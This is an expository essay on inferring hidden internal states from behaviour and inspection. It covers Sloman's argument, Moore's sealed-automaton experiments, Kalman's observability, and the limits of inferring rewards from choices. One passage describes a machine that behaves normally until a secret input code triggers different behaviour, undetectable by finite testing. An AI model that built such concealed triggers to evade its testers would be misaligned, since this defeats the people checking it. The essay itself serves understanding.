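# Inferring internal control states from behaviour and from physical inspection

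## Sloman's argument and the terms it uses

An internal control state is a state inside a system that helps determine what the system does, whether the effect is a visible movement or a change in another internal state. A person's intention to leave a party early is a control state, and so is an oven's temperature setting. Finding out which control states a system is in, when nobody can look them up, is part of the old philosophical problem of other minds, which asks how anyone can know what another creature thinks or feels, or that it thinks and feels at all. Doctors with unresponsive patients, neuroscientists, software engineers and people who study artificial neural networks face practical versions of the same difficulty.

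Two obvious ways to infer a system's internal control states are behavioural inference and physical inspection. Behavioural inference relies on the system's inputs and outputs alone, as when a chess player guesses an opponent's plan from the moves. Physical inspection means measuring the system's parts, such as brain tissue or the transistors on a chip.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, gave a general reason for distrusting inferences about internal control states from either behaviour or physical inspection. In *The mind as a control system* (1993), he argued that the states that control a complex, mind-like system need not match its circumstances or behaviour. He added that many of these states belong to something more like software than hardware, so opening up the system gives little hope of checking them.

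### A thermostat and a word processor

Sloman's example of a very simple control system is a thermostat, which has two control states, its temperature reading and the temperature somebody has set by turning a knob. In an old-fashioned wall thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room warms or cools, and the amount of bend is the reading. When the reading falls below the set temperature, the heating comes on and stays on until the reading reaches the set temperature again.

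The thermostat's reading is a belief-like state, meaning a control state that depends mainly on incoming information. The set temperature is a desire-like state, meaning a control state that starts, sustains or stops processes. A reading that differs from the room's temperature is wrong, but when the set temperature differs from it, the heating changes the room's temperature to match. This description does not imply that thermostats have beliefs, since a thermostat cannot draw a conclusion from its reading or use the reading for anything besides controlling the heating.

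Even for a thermostat, behaviour alone does not reveal the set temperature. Let *T* be the room temperature, *e* the error of the sensor and *s* the set temperature. The heating runs when *T* + *e* is below *s*, or equivalently when *T* is below *s* − *e*. Someone who warms and cools the room and watches the boiler can measure *s* − *e* precisely, but cannot determine *s* and *e* separately. An accurate thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves just like one that reads two degrees too high and is set to 22. The set temperature is identifiable, meaning that the evidence fixes it uniquely given stated assumptions, only for an observer who assumes that the sensor is accurate. An observer who takes off the cover can examine the two control states separately, because each has its own physical part, the strip for the sensed temperature and the knob for the set temperature.

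Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, counts the word processor among the familiar virtual machines, along with chess programs, email systems and operating systems. A virtual machine is a running system of interacting parts that exists in hardware but that people describe in non-physical terms. The parts of a word processor include paragraphs, margins and footnotes. A paragraph can be too long, come before another paragraph, or run onto the next page. It is not part of the computer in the way that the fan is, because its characters may sit in scattered memory cells, the operating system may move them while the user types, and a computer with quite different circuits can hold the same paragraph.

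The inspector of a word processor needs a mapping from lower-level states to the higher-level states they count as. Sloman gives several reasons to expect this mapping to be messy. Very different hardware can run the same virtual machine. Within a single computer, scheduling and memory management keep changing which physical events correspond to which virtual ones. The same sequence of operations on bits can amount to quite different processes, depending on the program in which it occurs. Two virtual components can also contain each other, which is impossible for physical objects.

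Sloman holds that virtual machines are real and that events in a running program cause physical events. For example, lengthening a paragraph may make the printer use another sheet. He sees a similar kind of causation when poverty causes theft, although no physicist could define either. He also holds that a computer's physical states can determine what its virtual machine is doing even if logic and mathematics can't be used to derive a description of the virtual machine from physics. Physics has no concept of checkmate, so an inspector with a perfect record of every voltage in a chess computer could have all the facts that determine who is winning and still lack the rule for interpreting them.

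### Steps towards a mind-like system

Neither a thermostat nor a word processor is much like a mind. In his 1993 article, Sloman builds up to a mind-like system by adding features, and each addition weakens the connection between an inner state and anything an observer can record.

Many states exist at once within a system and change independently. Thirty independent on-off states allow 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion. The system as a whole is still in exactly one state at any moment, but people rarely want to know that overall state. They usually want to know about one of the thirty, and the other twenty-nine make it harder to identify.

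The states also share input and output channels. Suppose ten rooms each have a thermostat, and a single boiler runs whenever at least one thermostat reads below its set temperature. An observer who sees the boiler running can tell that at least one reading is too low, but not which. Similarly, people have one voice and one pair of hands for everything they want. Sloman's 2002 paper gives this limit on output as one reason why the processing inside a virtual machine may be far richer than its observable behaviour.

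His other reason is that most internal processes have no direct connection to the outside. Some control states act only by changing other control states, which makes them dispositions to produce new dispositions. A timer that lowers all ten set temperatures at night does not act on the boiler directly, and a rule that switches the timer off at weekends is a further step removed. Software has many such states. Sloman mentions programs that change the priority of waiting jobs, and programs that rewrite a stored plan after finding that it gets stuck in a loop.

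Finally, a mind-like system remains active even when nothing is happening to it. A thermostat in a room at constant temperature stays in the same state, but a person in that room compares plans, remembers a quarrel and changes her mind about dinner, so she may answer the same question differently at noon and at one o'clock. An observer with a complete log of everything that reached her in that hour would still not know her present state without also knowing her starting state and the rules governing her inner activity.

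Sloman's companion paper, *Semantics in an intelligent control system* (1994), described a mind as a control system that modifies itself, with one hierarchy of levels of control and a different hierarchy of levels of implementation. The distinction helps separate two kinds of remoteness. The weekend rule is remote from the boiler in control, because it governs the timer, which governs the thermostats. A paragraph is remote from the transistors in implementation, because it belongs to a machine that runs on another machine. Remoteness of control mainly makes behavioural inference harder, and remoteness of implementation mainly makes physical inspection harder. A human belief or wish may well be remote in both ways.

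### Grief

Sloman uses grief as an example of a human control state that bodily signs do not define. A mourner may weep and sleep badly, but may also sit through a meeting dry-eyed and answer sensibly while still grieving. An actor can weep on stage without grieving. Sloman explains grief in terms of the mourner's attention. Thoughts of the dead person keep interrupting the mourner's other thoughts, and attempts to put them aside fail. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, named this condition perturbance, a partial or total loss of control of attention.

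The account rests on a proposed architecture, meaning the parts of a mind and what each part does. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, conjectured that adult humans have three layers of processing, all active at once. A reactive layer responds automatically to triggers, a deliberative layer can consider what would happen if things were different, and a layer he calls meta-management monitors and partly controls the other processes. A filter protects deliberation from interruption, and its threshold rises and falls with the urgency and importance of the current task. In grief, the filter fails to keep out internal distractions.

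Luc Beaudoin, a co-author of the 1996 paper, has since explained where those distractions come from. Writing as luccogzest in *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, he describes attachment to a person as a widely spread set of control states: preferences, expectations, plans and sources of new motives, all concerning that person. The person's death disturbs all of them at once. His description does not include tears or identify a single place where an inspector might look for the attachment.

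Nobody can therefore settle whether a creature is grieving without knowing something about its architecture. Sloman points out that only a system with some control over its own attention can lose that control, so newborn babies and some people with brain damage may be incapable of grief in this sense. A dog that mopes after its owner's death may be grieving, or may be in a simpler state that looks the same from outside. Sloman makes the same point about fear. An automatic escape reaction can look exactly like an escape by an animal that has understood the threat and decided to run.

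All this is fairly slight evidence about human minds, because Wright and colleagues interpreted familiar experience in terms of a design and did not run an experiment. In *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, the psychologists Maria Miceli and Cristiano Castelfranchi found the architecture helpful for understanding grief and the loss of control that goes with it, but they objected that information processing is too narrow a basis for understanding human emotions and preferred to speak of the processing of motives. Other theorists define emotions by bodily changes and would reject the example at the outset. Sloman can partly answer them, since he accepts that being startled or frozen with terror is also an emotion, one that needs only the reactive layer.

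The dispute over the word does not much affect the problem of inference. The problem arises if people can be in a state that governs their thinking for months but shows outwardly only occasionally, and it seems hard to deny that they can. Love for one's family, which Sloman treats as a set of dispositions that are dormant most of the time, would raise the same problem.

### The argument in section 18

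The sceptical conclusion comes in section 18 of the 1993 article. Laid out as premises and conclusions, the reasoning is roughly this:

- Premise: in a system with the features described above, many control states correspond only weakly to the system's circumstances and to its behaviour.
- Conclusion: inferring those states from behaviour is unreliable.
- Premise: many of the states belong to virtual machines, whose parts have no simple mapping to physical parts.
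- Conclusion: opening the system and measuring what is inside offers little hope of checking the inference.
- Conclusion: knowledge of the inner states of such individuals is nearly impossible to get, and scepticism about other minds has that much in its favour.

Sloman restricts the claim to individuals "which we have not designed ourselves". The restriction matters because a programmer who has a word processor's source code, and a table showing which memory addresses hold which variables, can stop the program and read off a paragraph in seconds. The hardware and the virtual machine are the same as before, but the programmer knows how one maps onto the other. In his 2001 paper Sloman states the condition as access to the design specifications, which seems better, because somebody else's documents would serve the programmer just as well. Writing a program does not guarantee this knowledge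 either, since programs have bugs that surprise the people who wrote them.

The 2001 paper also strengthens the case against behavioural inference. Sloman argues that no amount of watching can determine the architecture of an animal or machine, because infinitely many architectures could produce any given lifetime of behaviour. Some of them would have no intelligible parts. He considers physical inspection just as hard and compares it to decompiling, which means recovering a high-level description of a program from its low-level form or traces. Brains present a further obstacle because the investigator may not know which physical level to examine. Either neurons or molecules might do most of the information processing.

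Sloman's scepticism is about the difficulty of finding out what internal states an animal has. Whether it has a meta-management layer, for example, is a factual question with a right answer, but the answer is hard to find. Philosophy students usually meet a different scepticism, in which the sceptic imagines a zombie, a being with all the inner workings of a person but no experience, and asks how anyone could tell the difference. Sloman rejects this, arguing that once somebody has fully described the supposed zombie's internal states and causal interactions, the claim that something is still missing stops making sense.

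### How far the logic carries

Weak correspondence between hidden states and behaviour does not by itself make inference unreliable. Suppose a hidden state *h* is either 0 or 1, and somebody chooses an input *u* of 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. The output *y* is 0 when *h* and *u* are equal and 1 when they differ. Whatever *h* is, *y* is 0 half the time, so the correlation between the hidden state and the behaviour is zero. An observer who sees only *y* therefore learns nothing about *h*, but one who also sees *u* and knows the rule connecting them can work out *h* on every trial.

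Many observations can also make up for a weak correlation. Suppose that some output agrees with a hidden two-valued state 51 times in 100. One observation is barely better than a guess, but a majority vote over about 6,800 independent observations gives the right answer roughly 95 times in 100. However, the state must stay the same throughout. In a system with Sloman's last feature, constant internal activity, the state may change long before enough observations have been collected.

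So the premise about weak correspondence is not enough to establish the conclusion. The argument also depends on the other features, namely shared channels, inner activity of unknown kind, and rules that the observer does not know. An observer who does know the rules can sometimes infer much more, and for some simple automata there is a proof that outputs alone are enough to recover the hidden state. But no amount of observing behaviour can reveal a process that never affects any output, even indirectly. Mind-like systems fall somewhere between these two extremes, and Sloman's description is too general to show where.

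A system's architecture is distinct from its current state, and the claim about infinitely many architectures is about architecture. A repairer who knows a make of boiler already knows its architecture and only has to find out which valve has stuck. It does not matter that many other possible boilers would make the same noise. The restriction to systems that nobody on the observer's side designed makes both the architecture and the state unknown, which is the hardest version of the problem and not the usual one. People who wonder about each other's feelings did not design one another, but they do share a species, and Sloman lists introspection among the proper constraints on theories of the human mind, along with evolutionary history, the effects of brain damage and what AI researchers have learnt about possible designs.

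Those constraints also weaken the point about infinity. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, yet physicists still draw conclusions from data. Some of the rival architectures are also absurdly large. Sloman argues elsewhere in the same 2001 paper that a purely reactive system with human abilities would probably need more time to evolve and a bigger brain than the physical universe allows, and he complains about people who confuse what could work in principle with what could work in practice. That complaint applies to his own argument, because an architecture that could not exist gives us no reason to doubt what people are like inside, even if it would behave like a person.

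"Nearly impossible" might mean that the evidence could never settle the matter, or that settling it would take more time, skill and equipment than anyone has. Sloman says outright that the obstacle to inferring control states from behaviour is one of principle, but his reasons for doubting physical inspection are mostly practical. Decompiling an old program is laborious, but engineers do it, and somebody may solve even a hard mapping problem. He allows that some questions about minds have to wait until new technology can probe a system more deeply. In the 2002 paper, Sloman is milder still. He says that hypotheses about a virtual machine have no guaranteed tests, and that the same is true in principle of any other deep scientific problem. On that reading, scepticism about other minds reduces to the ordinary uncertainty of a difficult science, which is a much weaker position than the 1993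 wording suggests and probably easier to defend.

In one respect, physical inspection might fail in principle, at least if the inspector looks only inside the body. A belief about the Eiffel Tower is about the tower partly because of how the believer is connected to it. If the tower fell down tonight, many true beliefs about it would become false without any change in the believers' brains. Sloman concludes that part of what realises such a state lies in the environment. The inspector would therefore have to measure the surroundings too, which makes the task larger but not hopeless.

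Sloman considers behavioural inference and physical inspection separately and finds each inadequate, but it does not follow that they fail together. Behaviour can show when a state changes, measurements can show which parts change at the same moment, and the two combined may support a mapping that neither would support alone. Sloman also assumes an observer who watches and measures but does not intervene. Intervening, or deliberately changing one state to see what else changes, can separate causes that observation alone cannot. In the example of the ten thermostats and the single boiler, turning the settings down one by one shows which room was calling for heat.

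Whether Sloman's pessimism is right about a given system therefore depends on four things, and it is worth asking about each of them separately.

- Which states does the observer want to know? The present value of one setting is a smaller prize than the whole architecture, and a yes-or-no answer about a state is a smaller prize than its full content.
- What access does the observer have? It may be to outputs only, to inputs as well, or to physical measurements, and the measurements may be coarse or fine. A system's own reports about itself count as outputs, and people can be angry or jealous without knowing it.
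- What does the observer know beforehand? The thermostat's setting was identifiable for someone who could assume an accurate sensor, and for nobody else.
- May the observer intervene, or only watch?

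## A sealed automaton tested from outside

A finite automaton is a machine that has a fixed number of possible states and moves between them in separate steps. It is simple enough for mathematicians to prove what an outsider can and cannot find out about it. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved such results in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He imagined a machine in a sealed box. A tester feeds in one symbol at a time and reads the output, which depends only on the machine's present state. The next state depends only on the present state and the input.

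Engineers now call such a device a Moore machine, and computer scientists still write programs that learn such machines. The algorithm in *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) learns only machines that, like Moore's own, are deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state always leads to the same next state.

### Four states and two inputs

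One of Moore's examples has four states, two inputs and two outputs:

| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the tester has this table but does not know which state the machine was in when the box arrived. She is much better placed than the observer in Sloman's argument, because she knows the whole design, chooses the inputs and reads the outputs without error.

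If the display shows 1 at the start, the machine is in state 4. If it shows 0, the machine may be in state 1, 2 or 3, and for any two of these some input separates them:

- States 1 and 2: input 0 takes state 1 to state 4, so the display changes to 1. It takes state 2 to state 1, so the display stays at 0.
- States 1 and 3: input 1 takes state 1 to state 3, which displays 0, and state 3 to state 4, which displays 1.
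- States 2 and 3: either input works, because state 3 always moves to state 4 and state 2 never does.

Yet no single test separates all three states. Every test must begin with 0 or 1. Input 0 sends both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, and input 1 sends both state 1 and state 2 to state 3. Whichever input comes first, two of the starting states lead to the same state, so later inputs cannot tell them apart. Opening the box at that point would not help either, unless the earlier state had left a physical trace that the table does not mention.

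With luck, the tester may still identify the starting state. If she begins with 0 and the machine started in state 2, the display stays at 0, which tells her the starting state. If she begins with 1, she can recognise state 3 in the same way. She cannot identify state 1 whichever input she chooses.

Moore compared this result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a precise measurement of a particle's position rules out a precise measurement of its momentum. *Empirical logic of finite automata* later took up the comparison, studying boxes with a known description and an unknown starting state, where confirming one statement about the box can make it impossible to confirm another. However, Moore's machine is in one definite state all along, and a second copy in the same state would solve the problem. The tester could give 0 to one box and 1 to the other. The two displays would then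 show 1 and 0 if the boxes had started in state 1, 0 and 0 for state 2, and 1 and 1 for state 3. A programmer can often get the same benefit by restarting a program from a saved state, but nobody can do that with a person.

### Finding the final state

The tester can work out the machine's final state from this test, even though she cannot always work out its starting state. Suppose the display shows 0 and she enters 0. If the display changes to 1, the machine is now in state 4, and if it stays at 0, the machine is now in state 1. If the display had shown 1 at the start, the machine would now be in state 2. So after one input she knows the present state and can use the table to predict the response to every later input. The input takes states 1 and 3 to the same state, so she cannot tell which of them the machine started in, but she has fewer possible present states to distinguish.

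People who ask about control states often want to know only the present one. Someone who wonders whether a colleague is angry does not need to know his mood when he arrived.

Moore proved that a test of this kind always exists when the tester knows the table and every two states are distinguishable. The tester starts with a list of all the states the machine might be in. She picks two and runs a test that separates them, which eliminates at least one. The remaining candidates move to new states according to the table, and some may merge, but their number never grows. She repeats this process until only one candidate is left.

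Moore showed that *n*(*n* − 1)/2 steps are enough for a machine with *n* states. Anatoly Karatsuba later lowered this to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 + 1 for a tester who chooses each input based on earlier outputs, and proved that some machines need that many steps.

A tester can sometimes work out the final state of a machine that makes random choices. *Adaptive Homing is in P* (2015) gives an example with three states, in which the same input in the same state can lead to different next states with different outputs. A tester who doesn't know the state enters input A. If the output is *p*, the machine is now in state 1 or 3, and she enters B. If the output is *q*, it is in state 2 or 3, and she enters A again. Either way, the next output shows which state the machine has reached. This works despite the random choices because someone who knew the previous state could always tell the next one from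 the input and output. For machines with this property that accept every input in every state, a test that identifies the final state exists exactly when one exists for each pair of states. A computer can check all the pairs in a time that grows only as a power of the number of states.

### Combination locks

All these results assume that the tester has the correct table. Without it, she is limited by another of Moore's theorems: for any machine and any finite set of tests, some different machine would have given the same results.

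Suppose a sealed box has displayed 0 after every input so far. It may have only one state and display 0 whatever the input, or it may be a lock that displays 1 only when the last forty inputs match a secret code. If the inputs are binary digits, there are 2⁴⁰ possible codes, about 1.1 trillion, and a tester entering one digit a second would need about 35,000 years to try them all. The lock needs only 41 states to keep track of how much of the code it has received. Even if the tester tried every forty-digit code and saw only zeros, the box might contain a lock with a longer code.

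Anyone could add such a lock to the four-state machine, so that it followed the table until the right code arrived and then did something else. If the code were longer than the longest test, every test would miss it. More generally, finite observation can set a lower limit on the number of states but never an upper one, as *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) concludes from Moore's proof.

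The right test would open a lock and so reveal it, but there are other differences that no test can detect. Suppose we add a state 5 to the four-state machine, with the same output and next states as state 2, and let input 1 take state 4 to state 5 instead of state 2. States 2 and 5 are then indistinguishable, because every test gives the same outputs from both. Moore proved that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, the smallest machine that behaves the same way is unique, except for the labels on its states. Here it is the original four-state machine. Tests from outside can identify that smallest machine, but not whether the box contains four states or five. Someone who opened the box might find separate parts for states 2 and 5.

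Moore showed that a tester can identify a machine, apart from labels and duplicate states, if she knows a limit on the number of states and the machine can get from any state to any other. Without the second condition, an early input may put part of the machine permanently out of reach. With four states, two inputs and two outputs, the table of next states has eight entries with four possible values each, and each state has one of two outputs. There are therefore 4⁸ × 2⁴, or 1,048,576, possible machines, many of which differ only in their labels. The tester lists each machine with each state it might be in. She then repeatedly picks two candidates that would give different outputs on some test, runs the test, and crosses off every candidate whose output was wrong. Each test removes at least one candidate from a finite list, so she must finish.

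The method soon becomes impractical. With ten states instead of four, the list has about 10²³ machines. Some of the work is unavoidable for any tester, because she may have to try a trillion codes even if she knows that the box has at most 41 states.

A tester can also assume that the machine is as simple as the evidence allows. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) defines characteristic samples, which are finite sets of recorded inputs and outputs that suffice for learning a machine with no redundant states. When two states display the same output, a sample must also include further inputs after which their outputs differ. Input 1 distinguishes states 1 and 3 of Moore's machine in this way. But which records suffice depends on the machine, so a tester who does not yet know the machine cannot be sure she has enough.

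Preferring the simplest machine that fits the observed behaviour is reasonable when nobody has a motive to build one that hides a state until it receives a particular input. It is less safe with people, who may hold a grievance for years and show it only when they hear a certain name.

### Kalman's test for hidden quantities

Many control states are quantities that change gradually, such as a thermostat's set temperature. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the control engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept of observability for such systems. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, defines a system as observable if each starting state produces a distinguishable sequence of outputs.

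Take a system with two quantities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, of which the tester can measure only *x*₁. At each step they change according to two rules:

- new *x*₁ = 0.5*x*₁ + *kx*₂
- new *x*₂ = 0.8*x*₂

The number *k* sets how strongly *x*₂ influences *x*₁. If *k* is 0 and *x*₁ starts at 10, the readings are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, whatever the value of *x*₂. Now suppose that *k* is 1 and the first two readings are 10 and 8. Half of 10 is 5, so the other 3 must have come from *x*₂, which therefore started at 3. The tester has inferred *x*₂ from two readings of *x*₁ without measuring it directly. She can check her answer against the third reading, which should be 6.4.

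Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, set out a general test for linear systems, in which each quantity changes by a weighted sum of the others and of the inputs. He stated it for continuous time and noted that his theorems also hold, with small changes, for separate steps. In the system above, the first reading is 1 times *x*₁ plus 0 times *x*₂, which gives the row (1, 0). The second is 0.5 times *x*₁ plus *k* times *x*₂, which gives (0.5, *k*). The system is observable if neither row is a multiple of the other. When *k* is 0, the second row is half the first, so the second reading adds no information. With *n* quantities, the tester checks that the rows for *n* successive readings have rank *n*, which means the readings determine all *n* quantities.

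In a linear system, an input adds a known amount to the later readings, which the tester can subtract. If every pair of starting states can be told apart by some test, one run is therefore enough to find the starting state, whatever inputs she chooses. The tester of Moore's four-state box faced a dilemma because its inputs merged some states while separating others, which inputs to a linear system cannot do.

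Her calculation also relied on knowing *k*. Without it, she could not tell a system in which *k* is 1 and *x*₂ starts at 3 from one in which *k* is 0.5 and *x*₂ starts at 6, because the readings would be identical. Kalman proved a general version of this for systems tested from rest. Inputs and outputs identify only the part of the system that the inputs can affect and the outputs can show, and only up to a change of coordinates, such as measuring *x*₂ in different units. He observed that Moore's theorem about the unique smallest machine concerns the same abstract facts. The thermostat's set temperature and sensor error raised a similar difficulty, and so do beliefs and desires when an observer sees only a person's choices.

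One of Kalman's examples is an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor in separate branches. The coil stores magnetic flux and the capacitor stores charge, so the circuit has two internal states. With suitably matched components, the current into the circuit depends on the difference between the two states and not on their sum. If the circuit starts from rest, any voltage changes both states by the same amount, so the difference stays at zero and the circuit behaves like an ordinary resistor. No electrical test from outside would then reveal the coil or the capacitor, but anyone who opened the box would see them.

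A hidden state may still cause a machine to fail. Kalman describes an analogue computer, a machine that represents quantities by voltages, with an unstable part that does not affect its output. Electrical noise disturbs that part, and the disturbance grows unnoticed until the voltages exceed the range in which the circuits work properly. The computer then stops functioning. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, complained that engineers had published many inaccurate stability analyses because they failed to account for everything happening inside their systems.

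### How much of the pessimism is mathematical

Moore's theorem about finite tests supports Sloman's claim that no amount of watching can determine an architecture. But the theorem holds for every finite machine, including one with a single state that always displays 0, so it cannot show that minds are especially hard to know. Any doubt it raises about what other people are like inside applies equally to the inside of a simple device.

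Moore's box is another case where inference is reliable despite weak correspondence. Three of its four states display the same output, but a tester needs only one input to identify the present state. A tester working from outside cannot detect processes that never affect the output. What she can find out about the rest depends on further assumptions about the system and about her.

One of these assumptions concerns noise. Suppose every reading of *x*₁ may be wrong by up to 0.1. If *k* is 1, the tester's estimate of *x*₂ is wrong by at most 0.15. If *k* is 0.01, she divides the same error by 0.01, so a true value of 3 might come out anywhere from −12 to 18. The system passes Kalman's test for observability in both cases, because the test depends only on whether *k* is zero. Later readings would not help much, since *x*₂ shrinks by a fifth at every step and its effect soon disappears in the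 noise.

The timing of measurements can cause similar trouble. A camera that photographs a pendulum exactly once per full swing shows it in the same place every time, so the pictures don't show its speed. Kalman showed that measuring an observable system only at certain intervals can make it unobservable, and he warned that near those intervals small errors can have large effects.

The number of states also affects how long testing can take. By Karatsuba's formula, a tester with the full table for a machine with thirty independent on-off switches may need nearly 6 × 10¹⁷ steps to identify its present state, or about 18,000 years at a million steps a second. That is the worst case, and a machine that displayed a different switch at each step would take thirty steps. The difficulty depends much more on how the states connect to the output than on how many there are.

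An unknown design is a serious obstacle, but in principle the tester can overcome it with either a limit on the number of states or a short list of possible designs. Somebody who knows that a box contains one of five machines needs at most four well-chosen tests to find out which, provided that no two of them can behave alike. People trying to understand one another are probably closer to this position than to that of Moore's tester with no table, although nobody has written down the list of possible designs for people.

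The assumption that the architecture can change gives Sloman's case its strongest support. Suppose the four-state machine could rewrite its own table. If it did so by a fixed rule, Moore's theorems would still apply, because the table would count as part of the state, but the machine would then have 4 × 1,048,576 states, a little over four million. If some changes were irreversible, as learning and ageing often are, the tester could no longer be sure of identifying the whole machine, because parts of it would be gone before she could test them. If something outside the box rewired it at unknown times, her earlier results might no longer apply.

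## Telling beliefs from desires by watching choices

Someone who sees only when a boiler runs cannot tell whether its thermostat is set to 20 degrees with an accurate sensor or to 22 degrees with a sensor that reads two degrees too high. People's choices raise the same difficulty. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry morning may expect rain, or he may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet.

Watching the boiler for longer doesn't separate the setting from the sensor's error. Turning an unmarked knob up by one degree doesn't either, since the heating then starts one degree higher whether or not the sensor is accurate. But if the knob has a scale and the observer sets it to 22, and the boiler starts when the room is at 20, she can infer that the sensor reads two degrees too high. Alternatively, she can fit a sensor she knows to be accurate, and the heating will then start at the set temperature.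 She might also use another device that depends on the same reading, such as a frost alarm that sounds when the reading falls below 5. If it sounds when the room is at 3, the sensor reads two degrees too high, and she can find the setting by adding two degrees to the room temperature at which the boiler starts.

All these methods assume that she knows how the thermostat uses its reading and its setting. If she doesn't, a device that turns the heat on when the room is below 20 degrees might be a working thermostat, or a device built to drive the room away from 20 degrees but wired backwards.

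### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that this last kind of doubt affects every attempt to infer what people want from what they do. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, from −1 to 1. The planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes.

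The observer knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds to each action, so she can already predict everything the person will do. She only has to find the planner and the reward function that produce this policy.

An observer can't infer an agent's reward function from its policy alone, because every reward function fits every policy when paired with a suitable planner, a rule that turns reward functions into policies. For any reward function *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces the observed policy. A less trivial problem is that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with *R* whatever *p* would do with −*R*. Then −*p* given −*R* produces the same policy as *p* given *R*, because the two minus signs cancel.

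Suppose a woman always orders tea when a café offers tea and coffee. She may value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and pick the higher, or value tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and pick the lower. Watching her in more cafés will not show which, because the item that ranks highest on any menu under a reward function *R* ranks lowest under −*R*. Armstrong and Mindermann stress this point because observing more environments does help with some other ambiguities about rewards.

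Milder versions of the problem are common, though nobody seriously thinks that people always choose what they want least. A man who smokes every day may want cigarettes more than he wants good health, or he may want to stop and keep failing. If he says that he wants to stop, that statement is also behaviour that the planner has to account for.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a natural response, preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward, picks out the wrong pairs. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

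Running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does, and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, which implies that the person never makes a mistake. The mirror image of any sensible pair is also about as simple as the original, because a program needs only two extra minus signs to produce it.

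The pair that most people would accept as correct is probably more complicated than these, because it must specify every bias and its strength. In anchoring experiments, for example, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number changes how much people will pay for goods. A correct planner would have to include this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

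The claims about absurd and mirror-image pairs have proofs, which hold if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Without that condition, someone could design a language where the correct pair has a one-character name. The claim that the correct pair is more complicated is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple rule that separates desires from errors.

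Simplicity may also be more useful than their result suggests. Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy works by running a planner on a reward function. Then the absurd pairs are short only because their programs can contain that one, and anyone who read the code would find a sensible planner and reward function inside. However, watching the smoker does not reveal the code, and the shortest program for his behaviour need not resemble what happens in his brain.

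Physical inspection might settle some of these cases. Someone who takes the cover off a thermostat can see whether the wiring is reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann are looking for the pair that fits human judgements about rationality, and they compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. That comparison suits the problem of deciding what would be good for the smoker, but it applies less well to Sloman's problem, because the smoker's control states are a question of fact.

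### What remains unknown when the planner is known

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, usually avoids the problem by assuming a planner. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains unknown about the reward under that assumption, even with unlimited data. They considered perfectly rational planners, which always take a best action, and noisy ones, which take better actions more often. In a common noisy model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value.

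Watching somebody's choices doesn't reveal whether they value a situation for itself or only for what it leads to. Suppose a commuter travels from home to the station and then to the office, and a reward that comes one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. If her only reward is 10 for reaching the office, the trip is worth 9 to her when she leaves home. Suppose instead that every step ending at the station earns 4.5 more and every step beginning there earns 5 less. Reaching the station is now worth 4.5 and reaching the office from there is worth 5, so the trip is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is again 9. The changes cancel in the same way on every other route from home. From the station, every option loses 5, so her preferences among them stay the same. Her choices therefore can't show whether she enjoys arriving at the station.

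Researchers call this trick potential shaping, and it works whatever number is attached to each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents it as a basic limit on what an expert's behaviour can reveal about the expert's rewards.

How the reward depends on luck also stays unknown. Suppose a man buys raffle tickets that win half the time. A win may be worth 10 to him and a loss nothing, or he may enjoy taking part and get 5 either way. The average is 5 in both cases, so he makes the same choices. If the organisers cut the chance of winning to one in ten, a ticket is worth 1 to him in the first case and still 5 in the second. His earlier choices fit any pair of rewards for winning and losing that adds up to 10, so a ticket at the new odds could be worth any amount to him, positive or negative.

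Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If rewards can depend on outcomes, then wherever the odds in a new environment differ from those in the old one, behaviour in the old environment puts no limit on what an action is worth in the new one. The ambiguity does little harm if the odds stay the same and the assumed planner is right, because somebody choosing on the man's behalf can then use any of the candidate rewards and still choose well.

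Mistakes can help reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. If a woman always chooses tea, the difference in value between tea and coffee might be tiny or enormous. If she chooses tea 73 per cent of the time, and the observer knows how noisy her choices are, the observer can use the Boltzmann model to calculate the difference. Skalse and colleagues found that perfectly rational behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined than Boltzmann-rational behaviour does.

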